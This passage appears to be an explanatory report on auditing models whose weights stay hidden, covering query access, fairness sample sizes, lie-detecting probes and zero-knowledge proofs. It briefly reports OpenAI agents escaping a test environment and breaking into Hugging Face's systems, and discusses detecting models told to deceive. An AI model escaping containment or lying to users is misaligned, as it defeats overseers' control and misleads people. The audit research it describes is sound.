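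A copy could also come close to the published F1 score of 0.683 without learning anything. Half of the clips show pain, so a program that always answered "pain" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Its accuracy would be only 50%, compared with 73% for the LSTM design. Outsiders should therefore compare several measures before they call a copy a match.

Training simpler designs is also worthwhile. On the still images, a network with about 12,000 learned parameters and no LSTM layers had an F1 of 0.794, well above the LSTM model's 0.722. Bilous and colleagues reply that the still images aren't the real task and that the simpler network is unsuitable for long videos. That is a reasonable defence, but the LSTM layers clearly aren't responsible for the model's score on still images.

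Some differences between groups were stable across copies. The LSTM's F1 was 0.680 for faces labelled Black and 0.765 for those labelled Caucasian, and each figure varied by only about 0.01 between seeds. Someone who trained the same design on SynPAIN would probably find the same gap, which would be a useful warning of a weakness in the hidden model if it was also trained on SynPAIN.

Matching the SynPAIN scores would show little about how well a retrained model works on real faces. When Bilous and colleagues trained and tested the same design on real faces from BioVid, its average F1 was only 0.519 and its accuracy was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

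They also conclude from BioVid that the choice of person matters much more than the choice of seed, because scores varied by about 0.25 between people while the average moved by only about 0.017 between two seeds. This comparison isn't fair, because an average over 87 people would typically vary by only about 0.027 (0.25/√87) even if every person's score changed at random from one run to the next. Comparing each person's scores under the two seeds would show whether the person matters more.

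### What a seed is worth

Bilous and colleagues report how many seeds they used but not the values. *YOLO11m-Based Artificial Intelligence Versus Orthopaedic Physician Panels* (Büyükdoğan, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2026) reports a single seed, 42, for a model trained to find torn shoulder tendons on MRI scans.

Knowing the random seed helps little if the training data is different, because the same starting weights will then lead to a different model. The number of seeds is more useful, since readers can learn from several runs how much the score varies by chance.

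The model in the shoulder study correctly classified 84.1% of 258 patients, judged against what surgeons saw when they operated. The paper gives many other details, including the name of the architecture, the learning rate, batch size and software versions. But Büyükdoğan and colleagues supplied neither the trained weights nor runnable code, and they acknowledge that outsiders can't reproduce how the model reached its answers.

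Someone rebuilding the model could easily misapply one of the researchers' rules. The model diagnoses a full tear only if it detects one on two neighbouring slices of the scan. The researchers had turned each scan of 17 to 21 slices into a 10-second video with 300 frames, so each slice fills about 15 frames in a row. They specify that the rule applies to slices, not frames. Someone who missed that sentence could write a program that counts two frames of the same slice, and a mistaken detection on one slice would then be enough to diagnose a full tear.

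## Testing the hidden model through queries

If the developer of a hybrid release adds query access, outsiders can send inputs to the trained model and see its answers. They can check the published score, try examples the developer didn't choose, and attribute their findings to one particular model.

### What queries add

Suppose the hospital lets outsiders submit patient records to its risk model, which classifies each one as "high risk" or "low risk". An outsider can submit the 1,000 validation records and compare the outputs with the labels. If 920 match, the outsider has reproduced the published score. If the hospital also published the model's output for each record, the outsider can compare the outputs one by one as well as the total.

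A mismatch is easier to interpret here than with a retrained copy, because the outsider's training can't have caused it. If the hidden model gets only 840 records right, the likely explanations are a mistake in the preprocessing, different labels or a different version of the model.

Outsiders can also submit cases that the validation set lacks, such as records of children or of patients who have a fever but take beta blockers. They could change one input at a time and look for odd results, such as a risk score that falls when a patient's temperature rises from 38 to 40 degrees.

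All of this depends on the answers coming from the model the hospital described. A developer may serve auditors a different model, and queries alone may not reveal the switch. Cryptographic proofs can show that an answer came from particular weights.

### The case for queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least query access for a meaningful audit. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the architecture and the trained model. Of these, only access to the trained model avoids underspecification.

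Query access is the weakest form of access to the trained model, and Cen and Alur count this as an advantage. Auditors don't see the weights or the training data, so the developer has less reason to refuse. Auditors can test a model before release, including on situations that haven't happened yet. They can also reuse the same test after the developer changes the architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

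Cen and Alur also compare auditing an AI hiring tool with auditing a company's human recruiters. Recruiters who know they are being watched can hide their real preferences, and they would take far too long to judge thousands of invented applications. Software can judge the same applications as often as the auditor likes. But Cen and Alur overstate their case when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, since later in the paper they list ensuring this as a problem for future work.

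### The case that queries are not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors therefore have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a failure that is rare or deliberately hidden.

The objection is much weaker for a very small model. If the hospital's network accepts ages from 0 to 100, temperatures from 35 to 42 degrees in tenths, and pulses from 30 to 200, there are only about 1.2 million possible combinations (101 × 71 × 171), and an auditor could query them all. The published architecture helps by showing that the model has no other inputs. A language model accepts far too many texts for anyone to do the same.

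Casper and colleagues list several kinds of test that need more than queries. A hybrid release makes some of them partly possible:

| Test | Access needed | Possible with a hybrid release and queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a test set or try to break the model by hand | Queries | Yes |
| Search for failures using the model's output probabilities | Probabilities | Only if the interface returns them |
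| Calculate which small change to an input would most affect the answer | Gradients, which come from the weights | Only on a retrained copy |
| Study what the model represents internally | Internal activations | Only on a retrained copy |
| Train the model further to bring out hidden abilities | Fine-tuning | Only on a retrained copy |
| Examine how the developer built the model | Code, data and documents | In part |

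Attacks designed on a copy can help test the hidden model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed language models by designing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor of a hybrid release could train a copy with the published architecture, look for inputs that make it fail, and submit those inputs to the hidden model to see whether it shares the weakness.

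Internal access matters most when an auditor wants evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to flatter users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only try many conversations and report that none showed the problem. With internal access, the auditor can check whether the model represents a user as conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues argue that if a second program can't recover this information from the model's internal activations, the auditor has stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't flatter users in this way.

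They also object that queries test the whole system at once, so an auditor can't separate the model from any filters around it. Cen and Alur see an advantage in testing the system from end to end. Both are right, because a wrong score matters to a patient whichever part caused it, and an engineer has to know which part to fix.

The two papers differ less than their conclusions suggest. Casper and colleagues don't dispute that queries are useful, and Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions and don't always provide what a harmed person needs to seek redress. Both groups want documents about how the developer built the system, at least for some audits. They disagree mainly about how much access to ask for beyond queries. Cen and Alur would add access where a particular question requires it, while Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the internals and the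 development records whenever the stakes warrant close scrutiny.

Developers could let auditors examine the model without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs auditors' programs on the model without letting them copy it, or a secure room at the developer's offices. In other fields, the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements.

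### How many queries an auditor needs

Many fairness audits compare selection rates, such as the share of men and the share of women whom a hiring tool recommends. An auditor can calculate these rates from the model's answers without knowing the correct ones, so unlabelled records are enough. A difference between groups can show the auditor where to investigate, but it doesn't prove unfairness. For example, a medical model may select one group of patients more often because that group really is sicker.

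If the auditor queries n randomly chosen people from each group, and the true selection rates are p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error for the difference is approximately

1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

The margin is widest when both rates are 50%. To get it down to 5 percentage points in that case, the auditor needs

n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 768.3

or about 770 queries per group.

| Margin for the difference | Queries per group, worst case |
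|---|---|
| ±10 points | 193 |
| ±5 points | 769 |
| ±2.5 points | 3,074 |
| ±1 point | 19,208 |

If both rates are near 10%, about 280 queries per group are enough for ±5 points.

The hospital's validation set is too small for this in the worst case. Its 200 patients over eighty and 800 younger ones give a margin of error of up to ±7.7 points. An outsider who has more records can narrow that margin by querying the model on them.

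The number of queries can determine whether an auditor can show that a model breaks a rule. Suppose the rule allows a gap of at most 5 points between two groups, and the auditor finds a gap of 8. With 200 queries per group, the margin of error is up to ±9.8 points, so the true gap could be on either side of the limit. With 3,000 per group, the margin is at most about ±2.5 points, so the model has clearly broken the rule.

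In the uncertain case, the result depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur point out that if the auditor presumes compliance, a developer gains by supplying as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes a violation, the developer has a reason to supply enough data to disprove it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of hiring software. Its rules call for "statistically significant" results, but the law doesn't specify which presumption applies.

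### Trading access for data and computing power

Auditors often get less than query access. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

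Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor who can't see inside a model can compensate with more queries or more computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out each of three audits, and varied its access to the model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's final answers. Higher levels added the raw score or probabilities behind each answer, then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers measured computing power by the number of learned parameters in the probe.

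| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are two groups' selection rates? | Does this answer belong to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 labelled replies per model |
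| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

They ran each combination 64 times, with different random choices.

More queries and a larger probe improved estimates of fairness gaps more than access to the model's internals did. Enlarging the probe reduced its average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, adding queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points. Adding access to the internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates.

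This makes sense, because a gap in selection rates is a fact about a model's answers. The benefit of computing power is more doubtful, because an auditor who has both rates can subtract one from the other with almost no computing power. Goyal and colleagues gave the probe a long list of inputs and distances between queries, and it had to work out the gap from these. Three other summaries gave similar results, but none supplied the two selection rates directly.

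The probe was also trained on 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps were known, and a real auditor might not have such a set. An auditor of a hybrid release could produce similar training data by training many models with the published architecture, at least if the model is small.

In this audit, a dishonest developer substitutes answers by receiving one input and returning the model's answer to another. For example, the hospital might receive a record that its model rates "high risk" but return the "low risk" answer for a similar patient. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

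With only yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average across the different amounts of data and probe sizes, access to the raw score added 0.08 and access to the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05. Adding queries beyond about 100 per model didn't help much.

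The result depends on how carefully a cheating developer chooses the substitute inputs. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes on which the model was about as confident as on the real input. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite answer, the model's raw scores were close to its cutoff, and a probe given those scores could detect the substitution almost perfectly.

A hybrid release with per-example outputs offers some protection because outsiders can resubmit the validation records and check whether any answers have changed. This check doesn't help with new records.

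**Lies.** For this audit, Goyal and colleagues used replies from Liars' Bench, a public collection. A user asked a language model whether a statement was true, and the model had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got a question wrong that it could otherwise answer correctly.

Most of the gain came from the first hidden layer the probe saw, the one closest to the output. It added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The average scores show how far data could replace access:

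| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 replies, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 replies, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 replies, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

With 3,000 replies, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. For Mistral, using deeper layers kept improving the score, and more data could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

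The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, models gave a different answer under pressure than they normally would, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more replies often made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, probably because they became too specialised.

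### How far to trust these results

The classifiers in the fairness and substitution audits were tiny, each with five numbers as input and 865 learned parameters. Goyal and colleagues trained them all on artificial data. These classifiers are closer to the hospital's network than to a commercial language model. The lie-detection audit used large models, but it covered only one task and used ready-made test material.

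Its text-only probe was also a weak baseline, because it received compressed word counts of the question and reply rather than their full text. An auditor who looked up whether each statement was true could probably have caught many of the lies without seeing any hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might achieve more with the same resources. Their contour charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so every combination looks better than it would in a typical run.

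An auditor who wants to measure a model's selection rates should ask for enough queries, while one who suspects that the developer is substituting answers needs more than yes-or-no replies. A rule that gives every auditor the same access would suit one of them badly.

### Does knowing the architecture help?

An auditor who has the architecture and query access knows which family of functions the hidden model belongs to. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked whether this knowledge can reduce the number of queries needed to estimate a gap in selection rates to within ε.

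Random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², whatever the model. Yan and Zhang found a better method for some linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cutoff. It works roughly like this:

1. Query a starting point.
2. Move one input up and down until the answer changes.
3. Keep halving the interval to find where the change happens.
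4. Repeat for every other input.
5. Use these turning points to calculate what share of each group the model selects.

The number of queries now grows roughly with d, the number of inputs. The auditor can choose whichever method needs fewer queries, so the total grows with the smaller of d and 1/ε². For ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400. The formulas leave out constants and smaller factors, so they don't give actual query counts, but they suggest that knowing the design helps a lot with three inputs and not at all with several thousand. The method also assumes that the inputs follow bell-shaped distributions and that the auditor knows how they vary within each group.

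The hospital's network is small enough to copy from its exact scores, even though it isn't linear. An auditor with a copy could calculate the network's selection rates for any population. Yan and Zhang proved that for sufficiently flexible families of models, in some cases no method needs substantially fewer queries than random sampling.

They also considered a developer who changes the model after the audit. The auditor can repeat the old queries, so the new model has to answer them the same way. Suppose one group has 800 possible records and the auditor has queried 400. If the architecture can produce any pattern of answers, the developer could switch to weights that keep those 400 answers and change all the others, moving the group's selection rate by as much as 50 points.

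Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that clever queries can't prevent this when a model is flexible enough to fit any answers. The gap between two groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. After an audit that covers a share a of one group and b of the other, the part of the range still open to the developer is

2 − (a + b)

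An auditor who has queried 10% of each group is therefore left with a range of 1.8, whichever records they chose. The formula also applies to an auditor who knows nothing about the architecture, since that auditor has to allow for every possible function. So publishing the architecture is necessary to do better than random sampling, but it isn't always enough.

Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on data about students' exams, criminal reoffending and income, using four types of model with many different settings. Each audit covered 10% of the data. More flexible models gave the developer more room to change the gap after the audit. Simple models left little room on the two larger datasets, but they were harder to audit on the smallest, which had only 395 students.

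The theory is hard to apply to large models even where it predicts an advantage. Yan and Zhang's practical algorithm has to train new models repeatedly while it chooses its queries, which would take far too much computation for a large neural network. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (2024) criticises their approach for focusing on reconstructing the whole model, and proposes estimating only the information the audit needs.

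Developers could also make audits easier by limiting future changes. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) gives a guarantee for audits of a model that may change only to others in a known, finite set. The number of examples the guarantee requires grows with the logarithm of the number of permitted models, so permitting more models adds relatively little work. A simpler safeguard is to repeat the audit with fresh records after each update.

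### Research that still needs weights

Query access supports many audits, but much other research depends on the weights. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed papers published between 2019 and 2024 that mentioned well-known language models. They found 258 uses of open models that required the weights, in 242 papers, and sorted them into seven categories. Many papers fall into more than one category.

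| Use | Share of the 258 | Possible through a closed model's interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model for a particular task | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining a model's internals | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compressing a model | 27% | No |
| Modifying a model in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continuing its general training | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing models on different hardware | 1% | No |

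These shares don't measure how often researchers in general need weights, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only sent prompts to open models. They also found 137 uses of closed models, all but eight of which involved only prompting. Those eight, which came from a separate search, involved fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's interface.

Researchers can still learn a lot about a model by prompting it when its weights are withheld. They have used prompts to test how well 26 models wrote code and whether 15 others misread altered images. But a team in Singapore found the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral responsible for refusing harmful requests and edited them to make the models harder to trick, which prompting alone would not have allowed.

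The hidden model in a hybrid release would mostly support the same kind of research as other closed models. Hardware testing is a partial exception, because outsiders can usually use a copy with random weights to measure whether the model would fit on a phone and how fast it would run.

Researchers who rely on queries also depend on the developer to keep the service stable. Miller and colleagues describe a study of ChatGPT's mathematical ability whose authors couldn't find out which version they were testing. While CSET was preparing its review, OpenAI cut the amount of data researchers could upload for fine-tuning from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes. When a developer withdraws an old version, outsiders can't repeat the experiments that used it. A hybrid developer that offers query access should therefore keep offering the version it described, under a fixed name, for as long as it expects people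 to rely on the published score.

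## Proving that the hidden weights earned the published score

A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still prove that they produced the published score. This kind of proof suits a hybrid release because the architecture and validation examples are already public, and only the weights, θ, have to stay hidden. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) lists revealing the architecture as one of its method's two main limitations, but that limitation doesn't affect a developer who has already published the architecture.

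### Committing to the weights

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights and a secret random number ρ (rho):

c = Commit(θ; ρ)

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that nobody can learn anything about θ from c, and binding, so that the developer can't feasibly find other weights that fit the same c.

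A simple alternative is a hash, a function that turns any file into a short string and gives a completely different string if one number in the file changes. But a plain hash is risky for a very small model, because someone who had copied the hospital's 21 numbers through queries could hash the copy to check whether it matched. The random number prevents this.

A commitment alone is no evidence of accuracy, since the hospital could commit to 21 numbers chosen at random.

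### Proving the score

The hospital next runs its model on the 1,000 validation records and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows weights that match c and that, with those weights, the published architecture classifies 920 of these records correctly. Anyone can check the proof using c, the architecture and the records. They learn nothing about the weights except that these claims are true. If the real count were 900, the hospital would have only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

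To make such a proof, the developer's software turns every step of the model's arithmetic into equations. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues show how to do this for the larger of two numbers, which is what the hospital's function σ needs, because it returns the larger of its input z and zero. Its output h must satisfy three conditions:

h × (h − z) = 0, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z

The equation allows only two values for h, zero and z. If z is −3, the condition h ≥ 0 rules out −3, so h must be 0. If z is 5, the condition h ≥ z rules out 0, so h must be 5.

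The software then combines all the equations into polynomials and commits to them. The checker tests these polynomials at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false one will almost certainly fail a test at a point drawn from a huge range. A recent system, described by Solberg (2026) in *Sable*, draws many of its random values from a range of about 2¹²⁴.

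These equations work on whole numbers, so the developer has to round the weights and intermediate results, which can change the model's answers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' image classifiers lost 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, and a cruder way of rounding divisions lowered other models' accuracy by about 10 points. Solberg's whole-number version of the language model Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The hospital should therefore publish the rounded model's score, because that is the model the proof covers.

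### Proving each answer or only the total

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* sets out a full procedure for proving that hidden weights earned a published score. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that people can check without contacting the developer. The developer converts the model into equations, makes a separate proof for each example, and packages the proofs for publication.

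The simplest package is a bundle of all the individual proofs. It includes the model's answer to every example, so readers can calculate any score they want. If the hospital published this bundle, readers wouldn't have to trust that the hidden weights produced the answers, as they do with ordinary per-example outputs.

The developer can also make a proof that checks all the others and reveals only the total. This takes more computing and hides the pattern of errors, but it gives imitators less to work with. Zero knowledge doesn't protect anything that outsiders can work out from the answers, and an imitator could reconstruct a model as small as the hospital's from its exact scores.

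### How far the cost has fallen

In 2024, the largest language model that *Verifiable evaluations* tested had about 250,000 parameters, and proving one token took 2,781 seconds. Proving one answer from a regression model with about 30 parameters took 0.1 seconds, so the hospital could probably have proved all 1,000 answers in a few minutes even then.

Proofs for larger models were possible but slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. Repeating the proof for each token of a 2,000-token reply would have taken more than 18 days.

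Progress since then has been very fast. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg, whose Sable is a rival system, reports that FlashProve has handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

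| System | Largest model | Proving time | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable evaluations*, 2024 | 250,000 parameters (language models only) | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass, plus the commitment | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

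Suppose a validation set has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each filling 1,024 tokens and needing a one-token answer. At FlashProve's reported speed of 111 tokens a second, one graphics processor could prove all the answers in just over two and a half hours. Even with a model more than a million times smaller, the 2024 system would have needed 32 days to prove 1,000 tokens one after another.

A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, at public prices for graphics processors. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them, so Sable is suitable for models whose weights are already public. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even faster method, which takes milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the model's weights, so a hybrid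 developer couldn't use it either.

By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, but checking every token of a longer reply requires a looser test. The system doesn't check random sampling, which chatbots commonly use to vary their replies. Its commitment guarantees secrecy for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without that limit.

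In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times normal inference. A developer could easily accept that for one validation set, but few would accept it for every answer they serve.

### Tying served answers to the same weights

A proof of the score shows that the developer has weights that earn it, but the developer could still give patients or customers answers from a cheaper model. To rule this out, the developer can attach to each answer a proof that it came from the weights behind c.

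*Verifiable evaluations* suggests two ways to make this practical. The developer can send each answer at once and the proof later, so that nobody has to wait for the proof. Or the developer can prove only the answers that users challenge, provided it doesn't know in advance which ones they will choose. If 5% of a service's answers differ from what the committed model would have produced, users who challenge 100 answers at random have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one.

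The hospital's proof should start from the patient's raw record and include the preprocessing. Otherwise the hospital could enter the wrong temperature, get the wrong score, and still supply a valid proof.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof is only as informative as the examples it covers, which may be mislabeled or leave out some kinds of patients.

The proof also doesn't rule out that the developer trained the model on the validation set. This is a serious gap in a hybrid release, because the developer had the examples before anyone else did. Luck and colleagues found that when a developer knows the audit examples in advance, a model can be certified as over 99% accurate yet get less than 30% of new examples right.

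The proof also depends on correct software. The mathematical protocol behind FlashProve has a computer-checked security proof, but Solberg notes that its developers have only tested the programs that implement it.

### Commit first, then reveal fresh examples

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, deal with memorised examples by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses the measure and the passing score.
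2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses fresh examples and reveals them.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves the score.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is high enough.

The developer can't adjust the model after step 3, because the new weights wouldn't match the commitment.

Swapping steps 2 and 3 makes the audit almost worthless. Suppose a dishonest developer sees 1,000 labelled records and then commits to a large network that has memorised them. The network labels those records correctly and labels everyone else "low risk". If 30% of new patients are high risk, it will be right about 70% of the time and miss every patient who needs urgent attention.

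| Order of events | Honest model's score | Memorising model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Examples first, then commitment | 92% | 100% |
| Commitment first, then fresh examples | About 92% | About 70% |

The developer could produce a valid zero-knowledge proof for all four scores. In the first row, the worse model wins.

The auditor can catch a model that is right only 70% of the time with just 50 fresh records, because such a model has only about a 1 in 1,400 chance of getting at least 45 of them right. Measuring a good model's accuracy precisely takes many more records.

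A hybrid release's published validation set can't serve as the fresh examples because the developer already has it. The hospital could commit to its 21 numbers today and let an outside auditor collect records from another hospital next month. Luck and colleagues warn against reusing such records to test the next version and recommend that auditors keep collecting new ones.

The auditor should also accept only one commitment per developer in each round. Otherwise a developer could commit to 20 models, prove all their scores, and advertise only the highest-scoring one, even if it came out on top by luck.

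On 512-token texts, Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the models' main operations, which the team measured separately, so a complete audit would probably take longer.

### Proving how the developer trained the model

The fresh-example test shows whether a model works on new cases, but not what data it was trained on. ZKAudit, a system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers training. The developer commits to each training example and proves every training step, from random or public starting weights to the final ones. An auditor can then ask a question about the hidden data or weights, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

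For a hybrid release, the obvious question is how many validation examples were also in the training data. The hospital could prove that none of its 1,000 validation patients appears in the committed records without revealing those records. An exact comparison would miss a patient whose record had changed slightly. In a similar audit for copyrighted images, ZKAudit measured the similarity between images, which should catch more near-copies.

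That audit cost $108 for a set of about 1,000 flower photographs. It cost at least $282 to prove the training itself for an image classifier with accuracy within one percentage point of normal. An audit of how a film recommender would have behaved after different training cost $8,456, because the developer had to prove the training twice. These are 2024 prices for small models.

The method doesn't stop the developer from tampering with the training data before committing to it. A proof of training also can't show how many other models the developer trained and discarded, so the published score may still be the best of 20.

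It is still impractical to prove how a large model was trained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes far more computation than running a model and each step depends on the last. Liang and colleagues cite a system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove each step of an image classifier's training. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with forms of fine-tuning that change only a small added part of a model, since the developer then has much less to prove.

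### What the alternatives ask outsiders to trust

A developer who can't afford zero-knowledge proofs has other ways to support its score, but each requires outsiders to trust someone or something more.

| Method | What outsiders have to trust | Who can see the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the checking software | Only the developer |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker, its hardware and the evaluation program | Only the developer |
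| Third party | The third party's honesty, skill and security | The developer and the third party |
| Signed report | The developer | Only the developer |

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how outsiders can tell what ran inside. The hardware calculates a hash of the program and its settings, called a measurement, and puts it in a report signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The report also includes a new code from the person requesting it, so the developer can't reuse an old report.

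*Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) applies this to AI evaluations. The developer loads its model into the enclave, the auditor loads the test examples and the evaluation program, and neither can see what the other supplied. The enclave runs the test, and the result goes into a public registry with the hardware's signed report. The hospital's evaluation program should also calculate the commitment c from the weights it receives, so that readers know which model produced the result.

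Keeping the test examples secret is an advantage over the procedure that Liang and colleagues describe, which lets the developer see them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some tests, such as those for cyberattack skills, contain dangerous information, and that any test loses its value if the developer trains on it. This concern is one reason OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rather than the fully secret one.

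An enclave also avoids most of the extra computing, because it runs the model normally. However, its security depends on hardware that may be in the developer's own building. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 processor protects against. Running the enclave at an independent data centre would reduce this risk.

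A trusted third party is the most familiar option. The hospital could give its 21 numbers to an independent statistician, who could check the score in an afternoon and ask awkward questions about the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that this works for valuable commercial models, because the third party would need rare expertise, very good security and the trust of both sides. They are probably too pessimistic, since large companies already show their confidential accounts to auditors. By the researchers' own figures, the average audit of an S&P 500 company costs $13 million, so expense alone wouldn't rule out using a third party.

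Signed reports require the most trust in the developer. Peng and Nair, who tested power-grid models for consistency, propose that developers with secret weights run the public tests themselves and publish signed or hashed records of the results. The records would identify the model version and include failures and tests that didn't apply. A signature shows who issued a report and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the reported results are true.

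Such reports are still worth having because they take almost no work to produce and put the developer on record. If the hospital signed a report that included its commitment c, a court or regulator could later demand the weights, check that they matched c, and run the tests again. A developer who expected that would have good reason to report honestly.

### OPEN-1B and a training run that anyone can check

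Publishing everything removes the need for zero-knowledge proofs. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, along with its full training data, code, and a copy of the weights saved every 100 training steps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders can repeat any training step on an ordinary computer and check that they get exactly the same result.

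Releasing the data and code isn't normally enough to prove that the hidden weights earned the published score, because computers round after each calculation and different machines add numbers in different orders. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Over a long training run, such differences produce different weights, so an auditor can't tell a harmless rounding difference from a small dishonest change.

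Gensyn wrote software that does every calculation in the same order on every supported machine. It also published a hash for each training step. An auditor repeats a step, hashes the result and compares that hash with the published one. A mismatch would show that the developer did something other than what it declared, such as training on secret examples.

No single auditor could repeat the whole run on one machine, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check different steps. Together, the checkers need to cover nearly all of the roughly 85,000 steps, because a group that checked 1,000 at random would have only about a 1.2% chance of finding a single false one.

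This kind of training is about five times slower than the usual method. Gensyn spent 29.5 days training the model on 48 processors. The model was trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model, and did worse on standard tests.

A hybrid developer can't offer the same check, because an auditor needs both the weights and the training data to repeat a step. But the developer could train with the same fixed-order arithmetic and publish a commitment after each step. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could then repeat selected steps at the developer's offices, and the commitments would prevent the developer from changing its records of the run before the audit.
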